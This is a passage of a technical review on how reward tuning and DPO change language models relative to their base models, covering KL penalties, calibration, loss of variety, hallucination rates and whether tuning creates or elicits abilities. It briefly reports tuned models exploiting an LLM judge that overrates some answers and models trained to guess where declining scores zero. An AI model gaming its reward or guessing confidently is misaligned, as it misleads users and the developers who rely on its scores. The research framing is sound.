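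With right-or-wrong rewards, many answers tie for the best score. Dymetman points out that, without a penalty, the objective then rates a model that repeats a single correct answer the same as one that spreads its probability over all of them. A weak penalty breaks the tie but may not preserve much variety. According to *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026), a β of 0.001 leaves effectively one solution when rewards differ, because small differences in reward become very large differences in probability. At that setting, a reward advantage of 0.01 multiplies an answer's relative probability by about 22,000.

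Some readers of the blog post didn't accept that concentrating on one answer is a fault. One argued that a model should usually produce the output that looks best, and that developers who want variety should reward it directly. A reply traced the disagreement to whether people want a decision-maker that acts in the world or a model of how texts are distributed. Someone who wants a decision-maker can regard the penalty as a temporary restraint that is useful because the reward model is imperfect, while someone who wants a model of text will regard closeness to the starting distribution as part of the goal. The mathematics is the same for both, so we can't use it to decide which description of the tuned model is better.

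### How close real training gets

Training moves towards the optimum in small steps, using one batch of sampled answers at a time, rather than listing every answer and applying the formula. The network may be unable to represent the optimum, or the algorithm may fail to find it.

Dymetman shows how badly this can go in an example small enough to calculate exactly. Each sequence has three tokens, drawn from three possible tokens, and is correct if its first and last tokens match. Nine of the 27 possible sequences are correct. The model being trained chooses the last token based only on the middle one, so it can't match the last token to the first directly, and its best strategy is to repeat one token. At β = 0.2 it puts 97% of its probability on the three sequences made of one repeated token, and at β = 0.1 it puts 97% on only one of them. The starting model, filtered for correct answers,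 would give about half its probability to the other six correct sequences. The same kind of model could have come much closer to this filtered distribution if trained directly to match it. With a very weak penalty, some collapse occurred even when the model could represent the target.

Large networks are far more flexible than this toy model, so we can infer little about them from the size of the effect here. But the toy model shows that training with a KL penalty can fail to produce the filtered starting model that the Bayesian reading describes.

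There is some evidence from real language models too. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026)

 compares two ways of loosening the penalty in human feedback training. One periodically replaces the starting model in the formula with the latest version of the tuned model, and the other leaves it alone and lowers β on a matching schedule. If every round reached its optimum, the two would give identical results. In that paper's experiments the replacements worked better, so at least some of the rounds must have stopped short.

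Where a run ends up also depends on when developers stop it. *Olmo 3* (2025) documents the training of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model in which the KL divergence grew gradually throughout. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping once the model has drifted a set distance. Other researchers had found that reward rises roughly with the square root of the KL divergence during human feedback training, and Korbak and colleagues concede that their Bayesian reading doesn't explain why.

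### Current practice

Since 2025, many developers of reasoning models have dropped the penalty. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an openly published training system, leaves it out because a model learning to produce long chains of thought can move far from its starting point anyway. It contrasts this with human feedback training, where the aim is to adjust behaviour without moving too far. *Magistral* (2025) removes the penalty for a similar reason, and because keeping a copy of the starting model to measure the drift takes computing power. The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists several more projects that did without it, and two that kept it and also reported substantial gains. In one project's test, the penalty pulled the model back so close to its starting point that improvement almost stopped.

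These results weaken Korbak and colleagues' 2022 argument. Maximising reward without a penalty evidently doesn't have to ruin a model, at least when a program checks the answers and training stops in time. PPO and similar algorithms also limit how far the model moves in each step. For this reason, Jacob Hilton had already predicted in the discussion of the blog post that a well-tuned PPO could do without the explicit penalty. Without the penalty, the starting model still affects the result because training begins from its weights and samples, but the formula no longer describes the target.

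Dropping the penalty doesn't prove that a model has moved far from its starting point, either. *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) reports that removing it barely changed a small model's accuracy on mathematics problems, and infers that the model had stayed fairly close to where it started. That inference is weak, since two models can get the same number of problems right while writing very different answers.

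Other developers keep the penalty but change the reference model it is measured from. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) found that a penalty made long training runs more stable, but gradually came to dominate the objective and slowed learning. To fix this, the reference was periodically reset to a recent version of the model. If each round reached its optimum, four rounds at β = 2 would have the same effect as one at β = 0.5. The probability of the neutral description of Frump would rise from 0.01 to 0.03, then 0.11, 0.28 and finally 0.54. Each round would skew the previous model only moderately, but together they would make the rarest answer the most common.

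Most of this evidence comes from training with answers that a program can check, so it applies less to human feedback. But the penalty is optional in training on human feedback too. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls it a hedge that limits the damage from a flawed reward without repairing the reward. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) used another language model to score answers that no program could check, and applied no penalty by default. Adding one at four strengths didn't stop the trained model from finding answers that its judge overrated. Applying the Bayesian reading to a particular chatbot therefore requires knowing how its developers trained it.

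### Direct preference optimisation

The same formula led to a way of training on human preferences without reinforcement learning. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, starts by solving the formula for the reward:

r(y) = β × log[q*(y) / p(y)] + β × log Z

If we know the starting model and the optimum, we can therefore work out the reward, apart from a constant that is the same for every answer to the prompt. DPO combines this with the Bradley-Terry model, a common assumption about raters. It assumes that the chance of a rater preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between the two answers' rewards. A difference of 0 means a 50% chance, and a difference of 2 means about 88%. Taking the difference cancels the constant, so DPO doesn't need Z, which nobody can calculate for a real language model.

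Developers can then train the model directly on pairs of answers, one that a rater preferred and one that the rater rejected:

loss = −log σ(β × log[q(preferred) / p(preferred)] − β × log[q(rejected) / p(rejected)])

The function σ turns a difference in rewards into a probability between 0 and 1. At the start of training, q equals p, so the predicted chance of the rater's choice is 50% and the loss is 0.69. Training lowers the loss by making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. The adjustments are largest where the model has the order most wrong. In the Frump example with β = 0.5, the predicted chance at the optimum that a rater prefers the neutral description (reward 2) to the compliment (reward 0) is 88%, as those rewards imply.

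DPO needs no separate reward model, and the model being trained doesn't have to write new answers during training. In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO did at least as well as PPO at controlling sentiment, summarising and holding a dialogue. In practice, DPO's results can still differ from those of reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that DPO moves towards a solution fixed by β and an existing set of comparisons, while reinforcement learning bases its updates on recent batches of answers.

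The DPO loss looks much like an ordinary prediction loss, except that what is predicted is which answer a rater chose. Under DPO's assumptions, this loss has the same optimum as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, so if tuning by one method gives the model a new target, tuning by the other does too. This is awkward for anyone who thinks that reinforcement learning in itself turns a predictor into something else.

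### From the target to the computation

The formula applies to whole answers, but a network outputs one token at a time. In the Frump example, the insult begins with "an" and the other completions begin with "a". The starting model gives "a" a probability of 40% and follows it with "well-known politician" 2.5% of the time. To match the optimum at β = 0.5, the tuned network has to raise the first probability to 92% and the second to 58%. The probability of the first word now depends on how highly the reward model scores the answers that begin with it.

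Many different computations could produce those figures. The network might estimate how each possible opening is likely to turn out, or it might simply have learned to avoid "an" after a politician's name. A program that filtered the starting model's answers could also produce the same completions at the same rates, without any new computation inside the network.

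## Measuring whether the tuned model still predicts text

The formula for the optimum does not determine how far any real model has moved from its starting point. Researchers can measure this by comparing the outputs of a base model and a model tuned from it. They usually compare perplexity on ordinary documents, calibration on questions with known answers, and the spread of answers to one prompt.

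### How to run the tests

Perplexity is the exponential of the prediction loss. A model that gives every token of a text a probability of one tenth has a perplexity of 10 on that text, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens each time. To compare a base model and its tuned version, a researcher feeds both the same documents, ideally ones published after their training data ends, and records the probability each model gave to each actual next token.

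To measure calibration on multiple-choice questions, the researcher records the probabilities the model gives to the letters A to D, groups the answers by probability, and checks how many in each group are right. If a model gives 90% to each of a hundred answers and 70 of them are right, the gap between probability and accuracy for that group is 0.2. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by group size.

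A researcher can measure the spread of a model's answers by sending one prompt many times and counting the different answers. The count depends on the sampling settings, especially temperature, which sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the program picks a token. If people's answers to the same question are on record, as they are for opinion surveys, the researcher can also compare how often the model and people give each answer.

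Only perplexity directly tests how well a model predicts human text, since calibration compares the model's confidence with how often it is right. A perfect predictor of what people write would reproduce their misconceptions, so it would be badly calibrated on questions where those misconceptions are common. Base models can do well on exam questions because most exam questions in their training text are followed by correct answers.

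### Worse prediction after tuning

*Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) used the perplexity test to compare Meta's base model Llama 2 with two tuned versions, Llama 2 Chat and Tulu 2. It also compared the openly documented OLMo with its own tuned version. The test texts included Wikipedia, web pages, scientific papers and BBC stories published after the models were developed. The tuned models consistently predicted these texts worse than their base models did. They also did worse on three collections of chat conversations and one of instructions with answers, even though these are much closer than web pages to what the models were tuned to write.

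Some of the tuned models' worse predictions might be due to unfamiliar formatting, since chat models learn to expect special markers around each turn of a conversation and a bare encyclopedia article has none. Li and colleagues' next experiment is some evidence against this. They trained both the base and the tuned model in each pair further on the kind of text being tested, which gave the tuned models a chance to get used to the format, but the tuned models still predicted worse. Li and colleagues conclude only that the lost ability isn't trivial to recover. The base models started ahead and also received the extra training, so longer training might still have closed the gap.

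Perplexity also heavily penalises a model that ranks the possible tokens correctly but gives too much probability to the highest-ranked ones. To check for this, Li and colleagues had models guess the last word of a story passage, ignored the probabilities, and counted how many wrong guesses each model ranked above the right one. With 7 billion parameters, base Llama 2 averaged 7.6 wrong guesses and the tuned version 10.0; with 70 billion, the averages were 6.2 and 8.6. So tuning had made the ranking worse as well. But the larger tuned model still got the word exactly right almost as often as its base model, 66.5% of the time against 67.6%.

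The tuned models were much more certain when continuing their own text, giving their most probable token an average probability of nearly 0.9. The base models stayed well below 0.7 on both human text and their own. On human text, the tuned models spread their probability over slightly more tokens than the base models did. The tuned models also had lower perplexity on their own text, but this mostly reflects how little that text varies, since any model predicts its own samples about as well as a predictor could.

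Li and colleagues collected 100 answers to each of 80 prompts and aligned them with software biologists use to compare protein and DNA sequences, to see what the answers had in common. When they asked a tuned Llama 2 for the main differences between Python and JavaScript, nearly all its answers shared several long passages, word for word and in the same order. Averaged over the prompts, the most common run of ten tokens appeared in 60% of the tuned model's answers, and about a quarter of the answers shared a run of 25 tokens, roughly a sentence. The base model's answers shared no such series of passages, even at sampling settings where the two models' answers had similar proportions of distinct phrases.

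### Why acting and predicting might conflict

Li and colleagues call the shared passages "anchor spans" and think they serve as an outline. Long answers can easily go wrong. If each token had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being a mistake the model couldn't recover from, 39% of 500-token answers would contain one. A model that has to reach a goal therefore does better if it keeps to passages from which it can reliably continue, which makes its own future text predictable. A model that predicts arbitrary documents has to preserve all the uncertainty about what their writers will put next. Li and colleagues argue that a network of fixed capacity must trade off reaching goals against predicting arbitrary documents, whatever the tuning method.

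The argument is strong for any single input, because the same probabilities can't be both narrow and spread out. But the two tasks usually involve different inputs. A network could keep its probabilities spread out in the middle of a news story and narrow them after a user's question. Limited capacity might make this harder, though Li and colleagues argue this from theory and don't measure the effect. Developers can also train for both, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT. The Llama 2 and OLMo results show what happened under particular training recipes, but are weaker evidence that it has to happen.

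### Calibration before and after tuning

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, explain why training a model to predict text should produce calibration. Suppose a base model assigns 70% probability to its top answer on questions where that answer is right only 60% of the time. It could reduce its loss by slightly lowering that probability whenever it is 70%. Pre-training should already have made such an easy improvement. They prove some steps of this argument and offer the rest as a conjecture.

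The argument no longer applies once the training signal is a reward. Suppose a well-calibrated model assigns 70% probability to one answer and 30% to another, and the reward model scores the more common answer one point higher, whether or not it is right. With a KL penalty of β = 0.5, the optimal policy gives the common answer about 95% of the time, though that answer is still right only 70% of the time. If the reward model scored correct answers higher instead, accuracy would rise along with confidence, so the damage to calibration depends on what the reward model favours.

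OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) made the effect widely known. A calibration curve plots how often answers are right against the probability the model gave them. On multiple-choice questions, the base model's curve ran close to the diagonal that marks a perfect match, and the tuned model's curve strayed from it. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites that report for the finding that tuning can hurt calibration even while accuracy improves. OpenAI compared one model before and after all of post-training, so the curves can't show which stage caused the change, or whether the chat format did.

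Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, separated the effect of the chat format from the effect of the tuned weights. They gave six pairs of base and tuned models multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, and tested each tuned model twice, once with the plain prompt used for the base model and once in chat format. The table gives the expected calibration error.

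| Model | Base | Tuned, plain prompt | Tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

On average, calibration error rose from 0.06 to 0.19 with the tuned weights and an unchanged format, then to 0.22 with the chat format. Most of the increase therefore came from the new weights. Accuracy rose by 3.7 percentage points with the first change and another 1.1 with the second. The increase in error ranged from 0.02 for the larger Llama to 0.32 for the smaller Gemma, so the harm tuning does to calibration depends heavily on the model.

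The same researchers found that tuned models were more confident in an answer when the conversation attributed it to the model rather than the user. The average difference was 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on how the researchers asked for the confidence. This extra confidence made calibration worse, so it was more than the answers' accuracy justified. A text predictor might have reason for some extra confidence if assistants are right more often than users in its training text.

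None of this isolates the effect of human feedback. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026), which compares base and tuned models at forecasting, notes that the tuned models also differ in instruction tuning, safety filtering and work on formatting, and that these effects can't be separated because Meta does not release the intermediate checkpoints. Nakkiran and colleagues were able to test an intermediate version. They compared the base model Mistral-7B with a version that had only instruction tuning and another that then went through DPO. The DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. This result comes from a single model family, but it fits their theory, since instruction tuning still rewards accurate token probabilities and DPO does not.

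In that experiment, the researchers sampled 50 answers to each open-ended question, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. Across more than 650 such evaluations, nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly. On mathematics problems, however, base models became underconfident when prompted to reason step by step, because their most common answer was nearly always right but made up only a modest share of the samples. The prompt caused this without any change to the weights, so poor calibration alone doesn't show that a model has stopped being a predictor. The wording of the question also matters, and *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) reports that Llama 2 Chat was more sensitive to paraphrase than base Llama 2.

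### Loss of variety

Newer models also give less varied answers after tuning, though much of the loss seems not to come from human raters. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 through each stage of its training. They drew 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The version trained to reason before answering lost 62% of the base model's variety during instruction tuning, which used worked answers from two other models. DPO removed another 4%, and reinforcement learning on checkable answers restored 4%. Developers made a version for direct chat by retraining that instruction-tuned model on broader data. After this second round of instruction tuning, its answers were 38% less varied than the base model's, and it then lost 23% to DPO and 5% to reinforcement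 learning. When developers applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, it kept 93% of its variety, but its answers were much less accurate.

The final models' answers converged in meaning, although their vocabulary was at least as varied as the base model's. Suppressing the written reasoning didn't restore the variety of meaning, so the narrowing was in the weights rather than the format of the answer.

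Some of the variety was lost because the tuned models gave fewer wrong answers. A model that gives five different wrong answers looks more varied than one that is always right, so Karouzos and colleagues repeated the measurement with correct answers only. On a test of following instructions, 83% of the drop in variety remained. On mathematics about 60% remained, and on one of the coding tests less than 10%. In creative writing, which has no correct answers, variety fell by 63%, yet a language model acting as judge preferred the tuned models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

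Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found more extreme cases. They asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model from 2024, for a random whole number from 1 to 100, and 78% of the replies were 42. People have favourite numbers too, so an accurate model of human text wouldn't pick evenly either, and a comparison with base models is more useful. Jang and colleagues gave three pairs of base and tuned models tasks such as choosing A 70% of the time and B 30%. They measured the share of probability that would have to move to turn the model's frequencies into the requested ones. On average, this was 0.19 to 0.20 for the base models and 0.34 to 0.54 for the tuned models.

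One of those tuned models, Mistral-7B-v0.3, had instruction tuning but, according to public descriptions, no human feedback training, and its error was still 0.45. In the OLMo 2 family the error grew at every stage, from 0.24 for the base model to 0.32 after instruction tuning, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after reinforcement learning on checkable answers. More training doesn't always increase the error. A version of Qwen2.5 trained on trillions of extra tokens of non-instruction material, mostly for coding, had a slightly lower error than its base model.

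### Narrow answers and lost knowledge

A model that always gives one answer may still have information about the others. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to describe the requested distribution instead of sampling from it, the average error fell from 0.52 to 0.03. But the prompt had already stated the distribution, so the model only needed to repeat it.

Their public opinion test is harder to dismiss. They took 100 questions from Pew Research Center surveys and had GPT-4o answer each in the role of 100 different people, with details such as age, income and party. They also repeated a smaller sample of these role and question combinations 50 times each, and 57% of them produced the same answer every time. The role-played answers differed from the real distribution of opinion by 0.46. When they asked the model directly what share of people would choose each option, its estimates were off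 by 0.22. The tuned model could therefore estimate public opinion much more accurately than its role-played answers suggested. Both figures come from the same tuned model, so they don't show whether its base model would have done better.

If a measurement of variety shows that an answer has become rare, the tuning may have removed the information behind it, or may only have made the model unlikely to give that answer to that prompt. Asking for the same information in another way sometimes shows which happened, but repeating the prompt does not.

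### How often current models guess

Developers of the strongest models rarely publish the base versions, so outsiders can't run these comparisons on them. Outsiders can still measure how often the finished product gives a wrong answer when it could have declined. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test for this with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. Their employer, the testing firm Artificial Analysis, now runs a revised version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which defines the "hallucination rate" as the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and refusals. A model with a higher rate can still give fewer wrong answers overall. One that gets 80 questions in 100 right, gets 15 wrong and declines 5 has a rate of 75%, while one that gets 20 right, gets 40 wrong and declines 40 has a rate of 50%.

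Current models differ widely. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published in November, gives rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol at maximum effort, the setting that lets a model work longest on each answer. In October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on the test's overall score, which rewards right answers and penalises wrong ones. The lowest rate in the firm's current results is 4%, for Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and the earlier Gemini 4 Argon at high effort.

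These gaps can't be attributed to human feedback, because the models differ in size, pre-training data, instruction tuning and sources of reward, and there are no base models to compare them with. The rates above also come from different effort settings. Even successive models from one company can differ widely. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 51%, down from 92% for its predecessor.

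Rewards computed by programs can encourage guessing even when no human rates the answers. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, drawing on work by Kalai and colleagues, explains that most benchmarks score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer. A guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 on average, so training on these scores favours guessing. But a base model may also guess, because in most text a question about a date is followed by a date. A model that guesses often may therefore still be predicting text, or tuning may have changed it completely.

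### Whose text the tuned model predicts

For some models and prompts, the answers vary so little that the skew from human text is large, which is hard to reconcile with Shanahan's description of a "slightly skewed" model. If 100 people explained the differences between Python and JavaScript, most of them would not write the same sentences in the same order. His suggestion that a tuned model is equivalent to a base model with a larger training set could still hold, but the added text would have to be so repetitive that it no longer resembled human writing as a whole.

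The larger Llama 2 Chat model correctly predicted the last word of a story almost as often as its base model did. Tuning made these models worse at predicting human text, but they kept most of the ability, at least on that task. BorisTheBrave's view that a model no longer predicts in any meaningful sense after reinforcement learning therefore goes too far in the other direction. Tuning did more to change the link between this ability and the models' answers to users. The probabilities the models give those answers are no longer good estimates of how often people would write them.

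Marks and colleagues' account, in which the model predicts what an Assistant character would write, explains the narrow answers better, since a character with settled habits might answer the same question in much the same way each time. The poor perplexity on chat data is harder to explain this way, though the Assistant that a model has learned to simulate may write quite differently from the assistants in those collections. Testing the model on its own Assistant's replies wouldn't show which account is right, because the model would predict those replies well on any of them.

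## Testing whether the base model could already do it

A tuned model can write very differently from its base model without being able to do anything new. To find out whether tuning taught a behaviour or only made it more common, researchers try to get the same behaviour from the base model without further training. They put instructions or a few examples in its prompt, or they sample many answers and look for a good one. If this works, the base model could already produce the behaviour and tuning made it reliable, which is called elicitation. If it fails, tuning may have taught the behaviour, but a better prompt or more samples might still have produced it from the base model.

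Li and Liu define elicitation and creation by what a model can practically produce within a limited budget of samples, search and training. The definition needs a budget because a language model gives almost every string some probability, so with unlimited samples it could produce almost anything. Whether a behaviour counts as elicited or created therefore depends partly on the tester's budget. For example, a tester who draws 1,000 samples will probably see a behaviour that occurs once in 500, but a tester who draws 10 usually won't.

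### A thousand examples

The best-known version of the elicitation view is the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *LIMA*. According to this hypothesis, a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, and later training teaches it which format to use with people. If that is right, a small number of examples should be enough to tune a model. They trained a 65-billion-parameter base model on 1,000 prompts with good answers, 750 of them from sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow. They used no reinforcement learning or human ratings.

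Crowd workers then compared the new model, LIMA, with other chatbots on 300 prompts. They judged LIMA's answer at least as good in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4. The figure was 65% against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback. They also tended to prefer LIMA to a copy of the same base model tuned on 52,000 examples. LIMA could hold a conversation of several turns even though its training data contained no such conversations, and adding 30 of them made it much better at this.

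So 1,000 examples can provide much of the training needed to turn a base model into a presentable chatbot. This doesn't prove that the base model already had all the abilities, and neither does the small amount of computing used to tune InstructGPT. LIMA and GPT-4 come from different base models, so comparing them mixes the effects of pre-training with those of tuning. Only the comparison with the copy tuned on 52,000 examples keeps the base model fixed.

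### Comparing models token by token

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked for more direct evidence. They had a tuned Llama 2 model answer 1,000 prompts, always taking its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the prompt and the answer so far, and checked where it ranked the token the tuned model had chosen. The tuned model's token was the base model's top choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. Two other pairs of 7-billion-parameter models gave similar results. Most of the tokens outside the top three concerned style or caution, such as "Thank", "However" and "sorry". The tuned and base models differed most near the start of an answer.

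The 77.7% agreement was measured with the base model continuing the tuned model's text at every position, so it doesn't show that the base model would have written that much of the answer on its own. An opening such as "Thank you for asking! The" is a strong sign that a helpful reply will follow. Without it, the base model might have written more questions, as GPT-3 did with the moon landing. If agreement at each token were independent, a base model that always took its top choice would match the tuned model's first 20 tokens less than 1% of the time. A few tokens can also determine the rest of an answer. For example, an answer that begins with "sorry" is probably a refusal.

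Comparing tokens by rank also misses changes in their probability. If a token is already the top choice at 40% and tuning raises it to 95%, its rank stays the same, so this comparison would miss much of the loss of variety that other researchers have measured in tuned models.

In a second experiment, Lin and colleagues let the base model write the whole answer. They put a general instruction and three worked examples before each request, all in the style of a polite, well-organised chatbot. With this prompt, the base versions of Mistral-7B and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 matched or beat their tuned versions on 1,000 instructions. This is better evidence that tuning brings out abilities the base model already had, because the researchers changed no weights and used the same three examples for every request.

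Prompting helped GPT-3 less than it helped later base models, since contractors still preferred InstructGPT even when GPT-3 was given the best prompt. The later models were stronger and may have been pre-trained on more chatbot-like text. They were also scored differently, so we can't tell which of these differences explains why prompting seemed to help them more.

### When more examples keep helping

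In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) objected that such experiments mostly measured style. They trained one copy of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 mathematics problems. On GSM8K, a test of school-level word problems, the first copy got 14.7% right and the second 46.5%. Yet GPT-4o, given the judging prompt from the LIMA experiments, chose the first copy's answer as better 84.4% of the time and the second's 0.24%. A preference test can therefore favour a model that is usually wrong, which weakens the evidence for LIMA. On questions that required combining several facts, however, GPT-4o favoured the more accurate copy.

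Raghavendra and colleagues also sorted the models' mistakes by type. Formatting errors mostly levelled off after 100 examples, but errors in reasoning and arithmetic kept falling as the training set grew to thousands. In *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026), a 1-billion-parameter model similarly needed very little supervised training to learn the form of an answer, then improved its reasoning during reinforcement learning.

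This is a good argument against the claim that tuning teaches only style, but a weaker argument that tuning creates abilities, because the score could rise for two reasons. The extra examples may have taught the model to solve problems it couldn't solve before. Or the base model may have already been able to solve most of them occasionally, and each batch of examples made it do so more often. Accuracy based on one answer per problem can't distinguish between these explanations.

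### The shortest program that reaches a score

Part of the trouble is that nobody had said exactly what "knowledge" or "superficial" meant. At the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) offered a definition in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*. They measure the complexity of a task by the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on it:

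complexity(task, score | model) = length of the shortest program that reaches the score with access to the model

Suppose a program has to score 75% on GSM8K. Without a language model, it would have to contain everything needed to read English and plan a calculation, so it would presumably be very long. If it can use a pre-trained model whose weights don't count towards its length, it only has to contain whatever turns that model into a solver. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is the claim that, for many complex tasks, a short program is enough if it can use a pre-trained model.

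No procedure can always find the shortest program, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues searched for short ones. Some contained a compressed prompt, others contained compressed examples to train the model on before it answered, and others contained a small set of additional weights. Without adaptation, the pre-trained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A 4,358-bit program, about as much information as a short paragraph, raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3's score to 72.2%, and a 151-kilobyte program raised it to 78.4%.

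Before post-training, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 needed a program of about 625 kilobytes to reach its best score on GSM8K and about 3 megabytes to reach its best score on a test of following instructions. After post-training, programs longer than about 1 kilobyte hardly improved its scores. Post-training cut the length of the program needed for a strong score by orders of magnitude. It also included training data for both tests, which could explain some of the drop.

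Both sides can cite these results. Someone who thinks tuning is superficial can point out that a 151-kilobyte file can't hold much mathematics or English, so most of what the adapted model uses must come from pre-training. Someone who thinks tuning matters can reply that post-training did a job that otherwise took hundreds of kilobytes or more. Post-training also raised the best GSM8K score of a smaller model, SmolLM3, from 58.4% to 82.8%. Kelsey Piper and her reader disagreed in much the same way.

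The new definition is also compatible with Raghavendra and colleagues' finding, because the program length needed depends on the target score. A short program may be enough for 78% even if 95% would take a far longer one. The pre-trained SmolLM3 reached its best GSM8K score only with a program of about 6.2 gigabytes, roughly the size of all the model's weights at 16 bits each, which would be odd to call superficial. Vergara-Browne and colleagues set no limit on how long a superficial adaptation can be, so they measure how superficial tuning is for each task and score rather than classifying it as superficial or not.

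A short program can be hard to find, just as a safe's combination can be short but hard to guess. The measure counts the length of the finished program but not the work of finding it.

### Many tries at a checkable problem

Most of the argument since 2025 has been about reinforcement learning on checkable answers rather than human feedback, and results from one may not carry over to the other. Checkable answers suit this test because each is either right or wrong, so researchers can sample a base model hundreds of times and count the correct answers.

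The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers to a problem is right. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will usually look unable to solve it when given one try (pass@1), but it has about a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 tries (pass@256).

Training can raise pass@1, the chance of solving a problem in one try, while lowering pass@256, the chance of solving it at least once in 256 tries. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 1% of the time, and training raises the first to 90% and lowers the second to zero. Average pass@1 rises from 1% to 45%, but average pass@256 falls from 92% to 50%.

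In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues found this pattern in real models. For mathematics, they compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained by reinforcement learning on checkable answers. The trained models did better with one try, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of tries. On one set of problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 tries. Tests on code and on problems with images gave similar results, though most of the starting models in those tests already had instruction tuning.

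Lucky guesses could produce such a result. Answers in AIME, an American school competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the working behind the answers. The base model had solved 25 of the hardest GSM8K problems, and for 24 of them at least one of its solutions was valid. The same was true of five out of six of the hardest AIME problems, leaving aside one unclear case. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the results on code, where an answer has to pass a set of tests.

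Yue and colleagues conclude that the training made models better at finding solutions the base model already had, but also lost some of those solutions. The improvement fits the view that a tuned model is a reweighted predictor, though the loss fits it less well. With or without a KL penalty, the optimal model is at least as likely as the base model to answer each training problem correctly, so a solution can disappear only if training falls short of the optimum or carries over badly to new problems. Pass@128 was much lower when they added a weak KL penalty, even though such a penalty might be expected to prevent the loss.

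A 7-billion-parameter model trained to predict the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, beat its base model however many tries each was given, which reinforcement learning had not achieved. Prediction added more new solutions than reinforcement learning here because the text came from a model that already had them.

### Problems that only the trained model solves

Some later results support Yue and colleagues. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 GSM8K problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The original model solved all 29 when sampled 64 times on each.

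*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 publicly released models, from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, with their starting models on physics and mathematics problems. The starting models already wrote out long reasoning, so they weren't strictly base models. Each model had eight tries per problem and a limit on answer length. When the limit was tight, 82% of the change in score came from whether models finished in time, and the starting models closed most of that gap when the limit was raised. Among finished answers, the trained models' were right more often. Problems that the starting model finished and got wrong all eight times contributed at most 2.1 percentage points, after subtracting the reverse cases. This is a generous estimate of new abilities, because eight failures are weak evidence that a model can't solve a problem. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only the trained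 models had solved, and just 3.5% of these held up on resampling or a close reading.

As Yang notes, other researchers had reported in 2025 that reinforcement learning expands what a model can solve if it goes on for long enough. *Ring-Zero* (2026) partly supports this at a much larger scale. As a trillion-parameter model trained, its pass@1024 rose early and then levelled off, while its pass@1 kept climbing. This suggests that the training first enabled the model to solve new problems and then mainly made it more reliable.

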